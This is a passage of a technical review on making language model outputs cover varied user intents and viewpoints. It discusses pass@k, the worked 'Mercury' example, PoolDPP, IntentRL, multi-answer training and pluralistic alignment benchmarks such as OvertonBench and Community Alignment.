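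NoveltyBench scores for newer models are hard to find. A table of creativity benchmarks in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) has a NoveltyBench column, but it is blank for Gemini 2.5 and for every Claude model from Claude Sonnet 4 on. The best evidence on newer models is therefore Kirsten and colleagues' count of names, which is a narrower test.

### pass@k is Chen and Karger's objective

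Programming benchmarks usually score a set of responses by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. This applies Chen and Karger's goal for search to programs.

Researchers usually estimate it from more than k samples. If n samples include c correct ones,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 5 correct samples out of 25, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 71%.

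Chen and Karger's system chose each document based on the earlier ones, whereas pass@k usually measures independent samples. A high pass@k score also helps only if there is a way to identify the correct sample. Tests can do this for a program, but the reader of several written answers has to do it themselves.

Post-training can raise pass@1 while hardly changing pass@k. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the Think model was right 93% of the time. With 16 attempts, every version that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved 94% to 97% of the problems.

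For an underspecified task, the tests represent only one possible intent. If a benchmark had separate tests for each intent and weighted each result by the share of users with that intent, pass@k would measure the share of users who get at least one satisfactory response. Agrawal and colleagues used this objective to choose search results.

### Three responses to "Mercury"

An example shows how this objective differs from scores that count variety. People who type "Mercury" may mean the planet, the chemical element or the Roman god. One set has three responses about the planet, and the other has one about each meaning. Suppose each response has an 80% chance of satisfying a user who wants the meaning it covers, independently of the other responses, and no chance of satisfying anyone else.

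If half of users mean the planet, the first set satisfies 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 49.6% of all users. In the second set, every user has exactly one matching response, so 80% are satisfied regardless of how many users have each intent.

| | Three on the planet | One on each meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied, at shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | 49.6% | 80% |
| Users satisfied, at shares of 96%, 2% and 2% | 95.2% | 80% |
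| α-nDCG with α = 0.5, at either set of shares | 0.676 | 1 |
| NoveltyBench utility as a fraction of its maximum, at either set of shares | 0.41 | 1 |

(The last row assumes that all responses are equally good and that the three about the planet are functionally equivalent.)

When 96% of users mean the planet, the varied set leaves many more people without a satisfactory response than three planet responses do. It still gets the higher variety score on both measures because neither accounts for how many users intend each meaning. With these numbers, three planet responses are better than one on each meaning whenever the planet's share is above about 81%.

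Adding intent shares to α-nDCG reverses its ranking of the two sets in the second case. If the candidate pool has at least three planet responses, the planet set then scores 1 and the varied set 0.71. But at shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the weighted score with α = 0.5 ranks a third set highest, one that covers the planet, the element and then the planet again. That set satisfies only 72% of users. Setting α to 0.5 counts a second planet response as half as valuable as the first, but it is really worth a fifth as much, because the first has already satisfied 80% of the people who wanted it. With α = 0.8, the weighted score correctly ranks a set with one response on each meaning highest.

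### When responses fail together

The 95.2% figure assumes that responses fail independently, so that if one planet response fails a user, the next still has an 80% chance of succeeding. But responses from the same model may repeat the same mistake or leave out the same information. For example, if 20% of the people who mean the planet want to know when it will next appear to move backwards across the sky, and none of the three responses includes this, they all fail the same users.

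Suppose that with probability c the three planet responses all succeed or all fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. If s is the share of users who mean the planet, the set satisfies

s · [0.8c + 0.992(1 − c)].

| c | Users satisfied at s = 50% | Users satisfied at s = 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.8% | 86.0% |
| 0.9 | 41.0% | 78.6% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 76.8% |

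The varied set still satisfies 80% of users on average, because each user has only one matching response. When c is above about 0.83, the varied set is better, even though only 4% of users want the element or the god. If c is 1, a second planet response adds nothing, which is what NoveltyBench assumes about equivalent responses.

Values this high are realistic. On the ambiguous programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44.0% with one sample and 52.1% with the best of 25. All 25 samples failed on almost half of the tasks, whereas the probability of this on any given task would be less than one in a million if each sample independently had a 44% chance of success. The results for 5, 10 and 25 samples correspond to values of c between 0.86 and 0.90. With values in that range, three planet responses in the Mercury example would satisfy about 79% of users when 96% want the planet. The comparison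 shows only that errors can be correlated enough to change which set of responses is better, because passing tests is not the same as satisfying readers.

The samples are drawn independently, but their results are correlated because they all depend on the same task. The model almost always succeeds on some tasks and almost never on others, so more sampling helps only with the tasks in between. A developer who knows only the average success rate will therefore expect far too much from extra samples.

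The same correlation undermines methods that treat differences among samples as a sign of an unclear request. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system that asks the user a question only if GPT-4.1 mini's samples behave differently. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, all the samples had the same wrong interpretation, so the system returned a wrong program without asking.

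## 2025 and 2026: producing responses that cover the intents

A search engine can cover a missed intent by moving up a page that it ranked too low, but selecting among a language model's responses can't cover an intent that none of them addresses. Researchers have therefore tried sampling far more responses than the user will see, having the model plan or list its answers before settling on one, and training it to cover more intents.

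### How often samples miss an intent

Suppose a model interprets a request in the same proportions as its users, so that an intent with share p has probability p in each sample. One sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.1 and k = 5, this is about 59%.

| Intent share | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
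|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If 70%, 20% and 10% of users want the three meanings of "UPS" and a model samples five responses in those proportions, an average of 13% of users get no response on the meaning they wanted, although three well-chosen responses could cover everyone. Mode collapse makes this worse. If the model gives the university a probability of only 1%, all five samples miss it 95% of the time.

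Some of these misses happen because independent samples can have the same meaning by chance. Arithmetic sampling makes this less likely. Software normally chooses a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Arithmetic sampling draws one random number and spaces the numbers for all k samples evenly from there, wrapping around from 1 to 0. Each number is still equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so the probability that any one sample produces a given response doesn't change.

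In *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, Sato (2026) proves that evenly spaced samples are certain to include an exact text of probability p once the number of samples, k, reaches 1/p. Ten evenly spaced samples must therefore include a text with a 10% probability, which ten independent samples would miss 35% of the time. The guarantee does not extend to an intent, because many different texts can serve the same intent, and the stretches they occupy may be scattered over the whole range. To bring related texts closer together, Sato reorders the model's vocabulary so that tokens with similar meanings, such as "Christmas" and "christmas", are neighbours.

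The test used ProtoQA, a set of questions that 100 people had answered. When asked what people usually do before leaving for work, 43 said shower, 30 said breakfast and 7 said lock the door. A set of three responses is scored by the number of people whose answers it includes, so ProtoQA measures intent coverage weighted by intent share. Even spacing covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more than independent sampling, and reordering the vocabulary added at most 0.33 percentage points. The method takes about two microseconds per token and does not affect the quality of individual responses.

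A method that keeps the model's own probabilities for each response can't do much better. If each response covers an intent with probability p, the probability that at least one of k responses covers it is at most k · p. So when p is 10%, five responses will all miss the intent at least half the time.

### Sampling many responses and selecting a few

The closest equivalent to reordering search results is to sample a large pool of responses and pick a few from it. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) introduces PoolDPP, which does this using a determinantal point process, a probability model in which sets of dissimilar items are more likely.

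PoolDPP needs a quality score and an embedding for each response. The quality of response y is

κ(y) = p(y)^(1/T),

where p(y) is the language model's probability of writing the whole response and T is a setting called the global temperature. The embedding is a list of numbers from a separate model, scaled to length 1. Multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding up the results gives their similarity s. PoolDPP then builds a table whose entry for responses i and j is √κᵢ · sᵢⱼ · √κⱼ, and the score of a set is the determinant of its table. For two responses, this is

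κ₁ · κ₂ · (1 − s²).

Suppose a pool of responses to "UPS" contains two about parcels, with qualities of 1 and 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95. A third response, about power supplies, has a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.3 to the first parcel response. The two parcel responses score 0.9 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.09, while the first parcel response and the power-supply response score 0.5 × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.46. The mixed pair scores higher unless the power-supply response's quality is below about 0.1. Two identical responses score zero regardless of quality.

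The global temperature, T, matters because the probabilities of whole texts differ enormously. It is not unusual for one long response to be 485 million times as likely as another. At T = 1, their qualities differ by the same factor, and similarity hardly matters. At T = 50, the factor is only about 1.5, so similarity determines the result. The best temperature differed between tasks, and finding it requires labelled examples or a target level of diversity.

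Finding the highest-scoring set is intractable, as it was for IA-Select. One version of PoolDPP adds responses greedily, and the other draws a random set with probability proportional to its score. The greedy version picks a set of K responses whose determinant is at least 1/(K!)² of the best possible, or 1/36 when K is 3. This guarantee is much weaker than IA-Select's 63%, though the two objectives use different scales.

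### PoolDPP on ambiguous database queries

The most relevant test used Ambrosia, a collection of questions about databases, many of them ambiguous. "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" can mean that the managers work in New York or that the employees do. The researchers took 100 such questions, each with two or three valid interpretations, and had Gemma 2 9B write 200 SQL database queries for each. They selected three queries per question and ran them.

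The table shows each method at the setting that covered the most interpretations. The middle column gives subtopic recall, treating each interpretation as a subtopic. K-means divides the pool into three groups by embedding and takes the most probable query from each. MMR here uses a query's probability in place of its similarity to the request.

| Selection | Valid interpretations covered | Selected queries that were valid |
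|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary samples | 23.3% | 39.4% |
| K-means | 24.0% | 36.4% |
| MMR | 24.6% | 33.1% |
| PoolDPP, random set | 24.4% | 37.5% |
| PoolDPP, greedy | 25.1% | 32.2% |

The greedy version requires writing 200 queries instead of three, and its gains were small. It covered 1.8 points more than ordinary sampling, a statistically significant difference, but its share of valid queries was 7.2 points lower. Its gain over K-means was not significant, and it led MMR by only half a point. At T = 1, its queries were valid almost as often as ordinary samples (39.2%) but covered only 23.8% of interpretations.

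Much of this is because the pool of queries lacks most of the valid interpretations. At the standard sampling temperature, 25 queries covered 31% of the valid interpretations and 200 covered 38%. Raising the temperature increased coverage to 42% at most. If the model wrote a correct query for an interpretation 2% of the time, only about 2% of 200-query pools would miss it. The model must therefore write correct queries for most of the missing interpretations much less than 2% of the time.

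The greedy version also missed interpretations that were in its pools, finding 25.1% of all interpretations when the pools contained 39.1%. No question had more than three interpretations, so a perfect selector could have found everything in the pool. Better selection could therefore add up to 14 points here. The other 61% of interpretations were not in the pools, so no selector could have found them.

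Almost all of the computation goes into sampling. In a test with 400 short text completions, sampling took about 20 seconds on one graphics processor, computing the embeddings took 0.2 seconds, and greedy selection took 13 milliseconds.

On mathematics problems, selecting diverse responses, as PoolDPP does, seems to leave the best response in a set about as good or better, while making the average response worse. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, at least one of ten ordinary samples was correct 92.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for ten greedily selected solutions. The share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 68% to 50%. On harder competition problems, the greedy version raised the chance of at least one correct solution from 73.5% to 77.7%. K-means reached 76.3%, which was not significantly different.

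### Comparison with MMR and IA-Select

MMR penalises a candidate only for its similarity to the closest response already chosen, whereas the determinant depends on the whole set. Suppose two chosen responses, one on parcels and one on power supplies, have a similarity of 0. Candidate A has a similarity of 0.71 to both, and candidate B has a similarity of 0.71 to the parcel response and 0 to the other. MMR gives A and B the same penalty. Adding B multiplies the determinant by its quality times 1 − 0.71², or about one half, but adding A brings the determinant to almost zero, because A's embedding is a mixture of the two already chosen. The half-point difference on Ambrosia suggests that this refinement rarely changed the outcome there.

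Like MMR, PoolDPP doesn't use a list of intents or their shares, which someone must supply to IA-Select. A response's probability can indicate popularity only if the model's preferences match those of its users. In the "Mercury" example where 96% of users mean the planet, IA-Select would choose three planet responses, while PoolDPP at a high global temperature would tend to choose one response for each meaning.

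PoolDPP depends heavily on what the embedding captures. The researchers edited correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, changing either the final answer or only the wording. In about 95% of comparisons, changing the wording moved the embedding further. When they added each solution's final answer to its embedding, ten selected solutions included a correct one 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for ordinary samples. This was close to the upper limit of 98.7%, the share of pools that contained a correct solution.

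That version used the same information that the test uses to score solutions, so it is not a general method. But the result agrees with Zhai and colleagues' experiment, which used written descriptions of the subtopics.

### Planning a response before writing it

A system can make the model vary its plan instead of filtering samples afterwards. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) splits sampling into two steps. The model first writes a short summary or a few keywords for its response at a high temperature. It then writes the response from the request and the summary at a lower temperature. The paper calls the summary an "intent", but it describes what the model plans to write, which may not be what the user wants.

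This varies the plan while adding fewer mistakes to the text than a higher temperature throughout would. If the meanings of "UPS" have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, doubling the temperature only for the choice of meaning raises the university's probability from 10% to about 20%. The chance that five samples all miss it then falls from 59% to 33%. The samples are still independent, so the (1 − p)^k rule still applies, with a larger p for rare meanings.

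The researchers didn't test ambiguous requests. Their clearest figures come from 182 competition programming problems, for which the model wrote a comment describing its plan before every few lines of code.

| | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 5 attempts | Solved with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 34 (18.7%) | 45 (25.0%) | 48 (26.4%) |
| Planning first | 30 (16.5%) | 50 (27.6%) | 55 (30.2%) |

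With planning, individual programs were slightly less likely to be correct, but a set of them was more likely to include a correct one. Five attempts with planning solved more problems than ten without it. The differences are only 4 to 7 problems, so chance may account for part of them. Using one temperature for both steps solved fewer problems in five or ten attempts than using separate temperatures, though still more than ordinary sampling. On mathematics problems, one temperature worked as well as two, so the benefit there probably came from spelling out each step.

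The method adds little computation beyond the extra tokens for the plans, but it still needs a full generation for every response. The most similar search method is xQuAD, which uses sub-queries to specify what each result should cover. But xQuAD accounts for the sub-queries that earlier results already cover, whereas here the model writes each plan independently. The gain also depends on having a way to recognise the correct program, as with any pass@k score.

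### Listing several answers in one output

A model that writes its answers one after another can avoid repeating itself, much as a search algorithm chooses each document based on those already listed. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to get several solutions to GSM8K problems: sampling each solution separately, asking for different solutions in a single output, and prompting repeatedly, each time showing the solutions so far and asking for another.

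The table gives results for two of the paper's five models. The last column is the number of distinct calculation steps as a share of all steps in the set.

| Model and method | Solutions obtained | Average accuracy | At least one correct | Distinct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, separate samples | 4.2 | 91% | 93% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, one list | 2.8 | 90% | 91% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, one at a time | 4.9 | 91% | 92% | 80% |
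| Qwen3-14B, separate samples | 4.9 | 94% | 96% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, one list | 3.6 | 92% | 94% | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B, one at a time | 5.0 | 73% | 83% | 59% |

Both sequential methods gave more varied solutions for all five models. The lists' lead is partly an artefact, because they contained fewer solutions and a smaller set has fewer chances to repeat a step. Asking for one solution at a time didn't have this advantage for these two models but still increased variety.

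The extra variety did not help the models find the right answer. For all five models, separate samples were the most likely to include at least one correct solution. The difference was usually only a few points, but asking Qwen3-14B for one solution at a time lowered its average accuracy from 94% to 73%. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the losses to solutions their software could not read. School mathematics is also a poor test of coverage because each problem has only one correct answer.

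The methods differ in speed and in how much computation they need. Separate samples can run at the same time on different processors. Generating a list takes one call, and a reasoning model can generate its reasoning once and reuse it for every solution, but each new token takes longer to produce as the text grows. Asking for one solution at a time takes one call per solution, and each call has to wait for the previous one to finish.

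Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of typicality, adds a probability to each answer in the list. For "UPS", the model might list a parcel response with a probability of 0.7, a power-supply response with 0.2 and a university response with 0.1. Repeated sampling from the same model might produce only the parcel response, because a model can often describe a range of answers that its samples don't reflect. Producing the list takes one generation and needs no training.

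The stated probabilities are the model's guesses about its own responses or about what is plausible. They are not based on counts of users, so they may not match the intent shares that IA-Select needs. As with any list, the quality of the best response depends on whether the model writes as well when it gives several answers as when it gives one.

For ambiguous requests, asking a model to list several answers seems to work better than sampling it repeatedly. Saparina and Lapata (2025) tested this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* using Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about a passage in which, for example, "he" can refer to two people. Five separate samples from Qwen3 4B included every valid answer for 17.9% of the ambiguous questions, and ten samples did so for 18.7%. Prompting the model to consider different interpretations and list an answer for each raised this to 35.8%,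 and asking it to state each interpretation beside its answer raised it to 45.5%.

### Training for variety

Training a model to cover the intents moves the extra computation from each request to a single training stage. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant to do this. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The reward is the quality of the responses plus a weight times the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity table, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In practice, the method adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the table, because the logarithm would otherwise fall towards minus infinity whenever two responses were nearly identical.

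A simpler reward, the average distance between responses, can be higher for two clusters of copies than for four unrelated responses. Suppose distance is 1 minus similarity, and two of four responses have identical embeddings while the other two point in exactly the opposite direction. Four of the six pairs are at distance 2 and the others at 0, for an average of 1.33. Four completely unrelated responses have an average distance of only 1. The determinant is 0 for the clusters and 1 for the unrelated responses.

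Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled each one 100 times. With an ordinary quality reward, the model kept recommending the same city. When they added average distance, two cities dominated. The determinant gave the widest range, and across a wider set of tasks they report responses that varied more in meaning with no loss of quality. Like MMR, however, the reward favors any kind of difference, so it can favor a list of varied inland cities that doesn't help someone who wants a beach holiday.

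### IntentRL: rewards for recall and precision

Saparina and Lapata trained models directly to cover multiple interpretations. Their method, IntentRL, teaches a model to reason about a question and then write up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. The training data contain the valid answers to each question but no descriptions of the interpretations. These answers can come from annotators who answered the same question differently.

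During training, the model writes 16 outputs for each question, and reinforcement learning makes those with higher rewards more likely. The software pairs the model's answers with the valid ones, using each answer at most once. A repeated answer therefore earns nothing, as in α-nDCG with α = 1. If the question has several valid answers, the reward is recall:

(valid answers found) / (all valid answers).

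If it has only one, the reward is precision:

(valid answers found) / (answers the model gave).

For database questions, an answer counts as found if running the query returns the right result. For questions about a passage, the software gives partial credit based on shared words.

In the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. An output that answers both interpretations gets a reward of 1, and so does one that adds a wrong third answer, because surplus answers do not lower recall. If the request were clear, an output with the right answer and one wrong extra would get only 1/2.

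The recall reward is Zhai and colleagues' subtopic recall, applied to a language model. Rewarding precision on clear questions discourages the model from offering unnecessary alternatives, which is also the purpose of selective diversification in search. Like subtopic recall, the rewards don't depend on how many users have each interpretation in mind.

### What IntentRL gained and what it cost

The table gives results on Ambrosia. The middle column shows the share of ambiguous questions for which the output, or the set of samples, included every valid answer. The last column shows how often answers to clear questions were correct. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model from March 2026.

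| Method | Every valid answer found | Answers to clear questions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, five or ten separate samples | 0.0% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted to list interpretations | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, same prompt | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, same prompt | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy correct outputs | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 74.1% | 74.7% |

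IntentRL found every valid answer four times as often as a prompted model with nearly 60 times as many parameters. Unlike the larger model, however, it was trained on 1,026 ambiguous questions from the same collection. The fairest comparison is with the model trained to copy correct outputs for those same questions, which IntentRL beat by 15 points.

On AmbiQT, another set of ambiguous database questions, IntentRL found every valid answer 49.1% of the time without further training. The prompted 235B model reached 38.2%, and the model trained to copy outputs fell to 9.1%. IntentRL's lead over the 235B model shrank from 56 points to 11, while its lead over the output-copying model grew to 40. IntentRL seems to have learned something general about ambiguity as well as patterns specific to one data set.

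The main drawback for users is surplus interpretations of clear questions. On Ambrosia, about a quarter of IntentRL's answers to such questions were wrong. On Abg-CoQA, only 40.7% were right, although the output included the right answer 90.9% of the time, which suggests that the model gave about two answers to a typical clear question. Training had not reduced the problem there, since 40.6% of the same model's answers were right when it was prompted without training. Estimates from web search put the share of ambiguous queries at only about one in six, so surplus answers could affect many more people than missing ones do.

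The mix of training questions strongly affects this balance. Saparina and Lapata repeated ambiguous questions until they outnumbered clear ones three to one. When they skipped this step, precision on clear Abg-CoQA questions rose from 40.7% to 82.1%, but the share of ambiguous questions for which the model gave every valid answer fell from 61.0% to 15.5%. A developer would have to choose a mix based on how often real requests are ambiguous and how much an extra answer bothers users.

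Training used five high-end graphics processors. The trained model needs only one generation per request, and the researchers found no loss on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. At least one of the model's answers was valid for 92.4% of ambiguous Ambrosia questions, compared with 87.8% for an earlier two-stage system. On AmbiQT, the earlier system did better, with 88.0% to the model's 84.7%. Coverage of every interpretation can therefore improve while the chance of at least one valid answer falls slightly.

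Users also have to tell the answers apart. Human evaluators judged that the stated interpretation matched its answer about 90% of the time, even though training had rewarded only the answers. Stated interpretations are especially helpful for database queries, since few people could tell from two SQL queries which films each would return.

IntentRL works less well when the model has to supply the facts. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, answered from memory, it scored 13.6 out of 100, compared with 6.3 for prompting. About 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five valid interpretations, and one has 41, too many for a short list to cover.

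### Multi-answer reinforcement learning

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to write a fixed number of different answers in one output. The reward for answers a₁ to a_K is

Σ 1[aᵢ is a correct answer],

where the bracket is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A separate reward encourages the model to keep its answers distinct.

If a question has only one correct answer, the sum is 1 when the set contains it and 0 otherwise, which is the same as pass@k, Chen and Karger's goal. If a question has several correct answers, the sum counts how many different ones the set contains. This is closer to the older search goal of showing as many relevant documents as possible, except that duplicates don't count. The reward treats all correct answers as equally valuable.

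The main test used DDXPlus, a set of medical cases that each give basic facts about a patient and a brief description of symptoms. Every condition plausible from this information counts as correct, so the task is closer to one doctor considering several possibilities than to different users having different intents. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases to give three diagnoses per case.

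| Method | Correct answers | First answer correct | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted for three | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1,131 |
| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Trained for one answer, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |

Training for three answers raised the share of correct answers from 0.62 to 0.79 and used 43% fewer tokens, compared with sampling the single-answer model three times. The accuracy of the first answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the single-answer model's two scores, 0.62 and 0.50, are inconsistent. Its "first" answer was a random pick from the three samples, so the two scores should be about equal.

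Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Puri and colleagues drew 30 diagnoses per case from each model. The single-answer model gave about four different diagnoses, while the multi-answer model gave about eight, including more correct ones.

Asking for a list caused the loss of first-answer accuracy. The single-answer model's accuracy also dropped to 0.42 when it was prompted for three diagnoses without further training. Training did not fix this, perhaps because the reward does not depend on the order of the diagnoses. A position discount like the one in nDCG would reward putting the most likely diagnosis first.

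On other tasks, the first answer was no less accurate. The researchers removed supporting passages from trivia questions to make the answers uncertain. Training for three answers raised the share of correct ones from 17% to 27%, and the first answer was right 19% of the time with either kind of training. On short programming tasks, first-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%, and the number of tokens fell by more than half.

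The variety of the programs is less impressive than their accuracy. The researchers counted two programs as different if their code was structured differently. One task was to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and they differ only in which intermediate results they store.

A second version of the training also asks for a confidence qᵢ from 0 to 1 in each answer. It subtracts from the reward the average of

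(qᵢ − 1[aᵢ is correct])²,

so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. On the medical cases, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the first answer from 0.16 to 0.01. On the trivia questions, the confidences still tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of the sets contained the correct answer.

Well-calibrated confidences could supply one input IA-Select needs, the chance that a response satisfies a user with a given intent, but not the share of users who have each intent. A model's 90% confidence in its answer about each meaning of "Mercury" can be well calibrated even if the model has no estimate of how many people mean the planet.

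## 2024 to 2026: users who disagree, and what to show them

Two users can send the same request with the same intent and still want different answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, though both groups want comfort.

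### Why a list of intents isn't enough

A user's reaction to the wrong answer can help distinguish the two cases. Someone tracking a parcel who gets an article on power supplies will think the system misunderstood the request, while a secular user who gets a religious reply will think it understood the request but answered badly.

Search metrics don't capture this difference. If the intent list for the message about a loss has one entry, "comfort", any sympathetic reply achieves full subtopic recall, and α-nDCG counts a second reply as repetition even if the first was religious and the second secular. A developer could split the entry in two and use IA-Select as before, with groups of users in place of intents. But six yes-or-no preferences, such as whether a user likes short replies or religious language, already produce 64 groups, and a user may care a lot about one preference and only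 a little about another.

Coverage scores also assume that an extra item does no harm beyond taking up a place. This is reasonable for a list, where readers can skip what they don't want, but less so for a single answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that adding one group's view to a response may lower another group's approval of it. Users may also want to read views they don't hold on a contested question, so knowing their opinion isn't enough to decide what to show them.

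Saparina and Lapata describe IntentRL's lists of interpretations as a form of pluralism, which usually means serving people with different values. But someone who asks for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" wants an answer to only one of its two readings.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

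- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, usually in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when asked to.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so the variety appears only over many samples.

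Overton pluralism resembles subtopic recall, with viewpoints as the subtopics, and distributional pluralism resembles a proportional list of search results. However, matching a population's views serves individuals poorly. Suppose 70% of people hold one view and 30% another, and each is satisfied only by an answer that reflects their own. A model that always gives the majority's answer satisfies 70% of them, while one that samples answers in proportion satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for modelling a population's views, for example to test a survey before running it.

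Post-training may replace variety across responses with variety within each response. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, post-trained models give longer responses that each combine information from several of the base model's samples. The study attributes most of the apparent loss of diversity in open-ended question answering to this and to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful content. A user who reads only one response would benefit, provided that it covers the range of views users hold.

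### OvertonBench: which viewpoints a response covers

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population. Each person answered three of 60 questions about values in their own words, then rated from 1 to 5 how well responses from eight models represented their view. They also voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used these votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a response as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the response at least 4 on average.

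The score for a question is the share of viewpoints covered. A second version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6 = 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
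| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | |
| Covering only the largest viewpoint | | 0.52 |
| Best of all eight responses for each viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On the weighted score, every model except DeepSeek V3 did worse than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy on average because their members rate the same response differently. The threshold of 4 also makes the test strict, since people may not give that rating to a response that mentions their view only briefly.

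The last row treats the eight responses as a response set. Together they cover far more viewpoints than a typical single response, but they still miss nearly a third, and a user would have to read all eight.

This kind of score can reward a model for padding its responses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with validity, because a model can otherwise seem more pluralistic by adding views that nobody supports. It also recommends merging paraphrases, so that one position stated twice doesn't count as two.

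Coverage and neutrality are different, because a bland centrist answer may seem neutral while leaving out most viewpoints. Among the seven models that also appeared in an earlier study of political slant, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

### Community Alignment: people can't choose what they aren't shown

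To learn what users value, developers usually collect preference data, in which people choose the best of several candidate responses to a prompt. If every candidate reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, people who would prefer a religious one have no way to show it. The candidate pool problem therefore limits what the system can learn about its users as well as what it can show them.

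Zhang, Milli and colleagues first measured how far people and models differ. They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts and responses chosen to vary in values. They placed people's choices on two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from survival values, meaning concern with economic and physical security, to individual autonomy. People's scores spread widely over both scales, but the English responses of 21 models were nearly all secular and focused on autonomy. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range, and the rest were more traditional or more concerned with security than any model's.

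That gap may be somewhat exaggerated. Each person saw 20 prompts, and only about 14 concerned these two scales, so each person's scores rest on few choices and would vary even if everyone had the same values. This noise doesn't affect the finding that the models' responses were narrow.

Only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output, without naming any values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, so the models could evidently write such responses but rarely did so by default. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

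The researchers next tested whether varied candidates improve training. GPT-4o played a user with a particular value and chose among candidate responses, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, the trained models reflected that value hardly more often than the original model. With varied candidates from one model, the trained models reflected it better than the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows that models can learn a preference from varied candidates, but not that people would like the trained models.

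Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidate responses. Researchers can use these judgments to estimate how many users prefer each kind of answer, much as they use click logs to estimate how many users have each intent.

### PALM: a few models for every weighting

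Training a separate model for every user would be too expensive. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a small portfolio of models instead, chosen so that every user has a nearly ideal one. The algorithm is called PALM.

PALM describes a user's preferences as weights on a fixed list of rewards, such as helpfulness and brevity. The weights w₁ to w_d are at least 0 and add up to 1. A model's value to that user is

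J = Σ wᵢ · Rᵢ − f,

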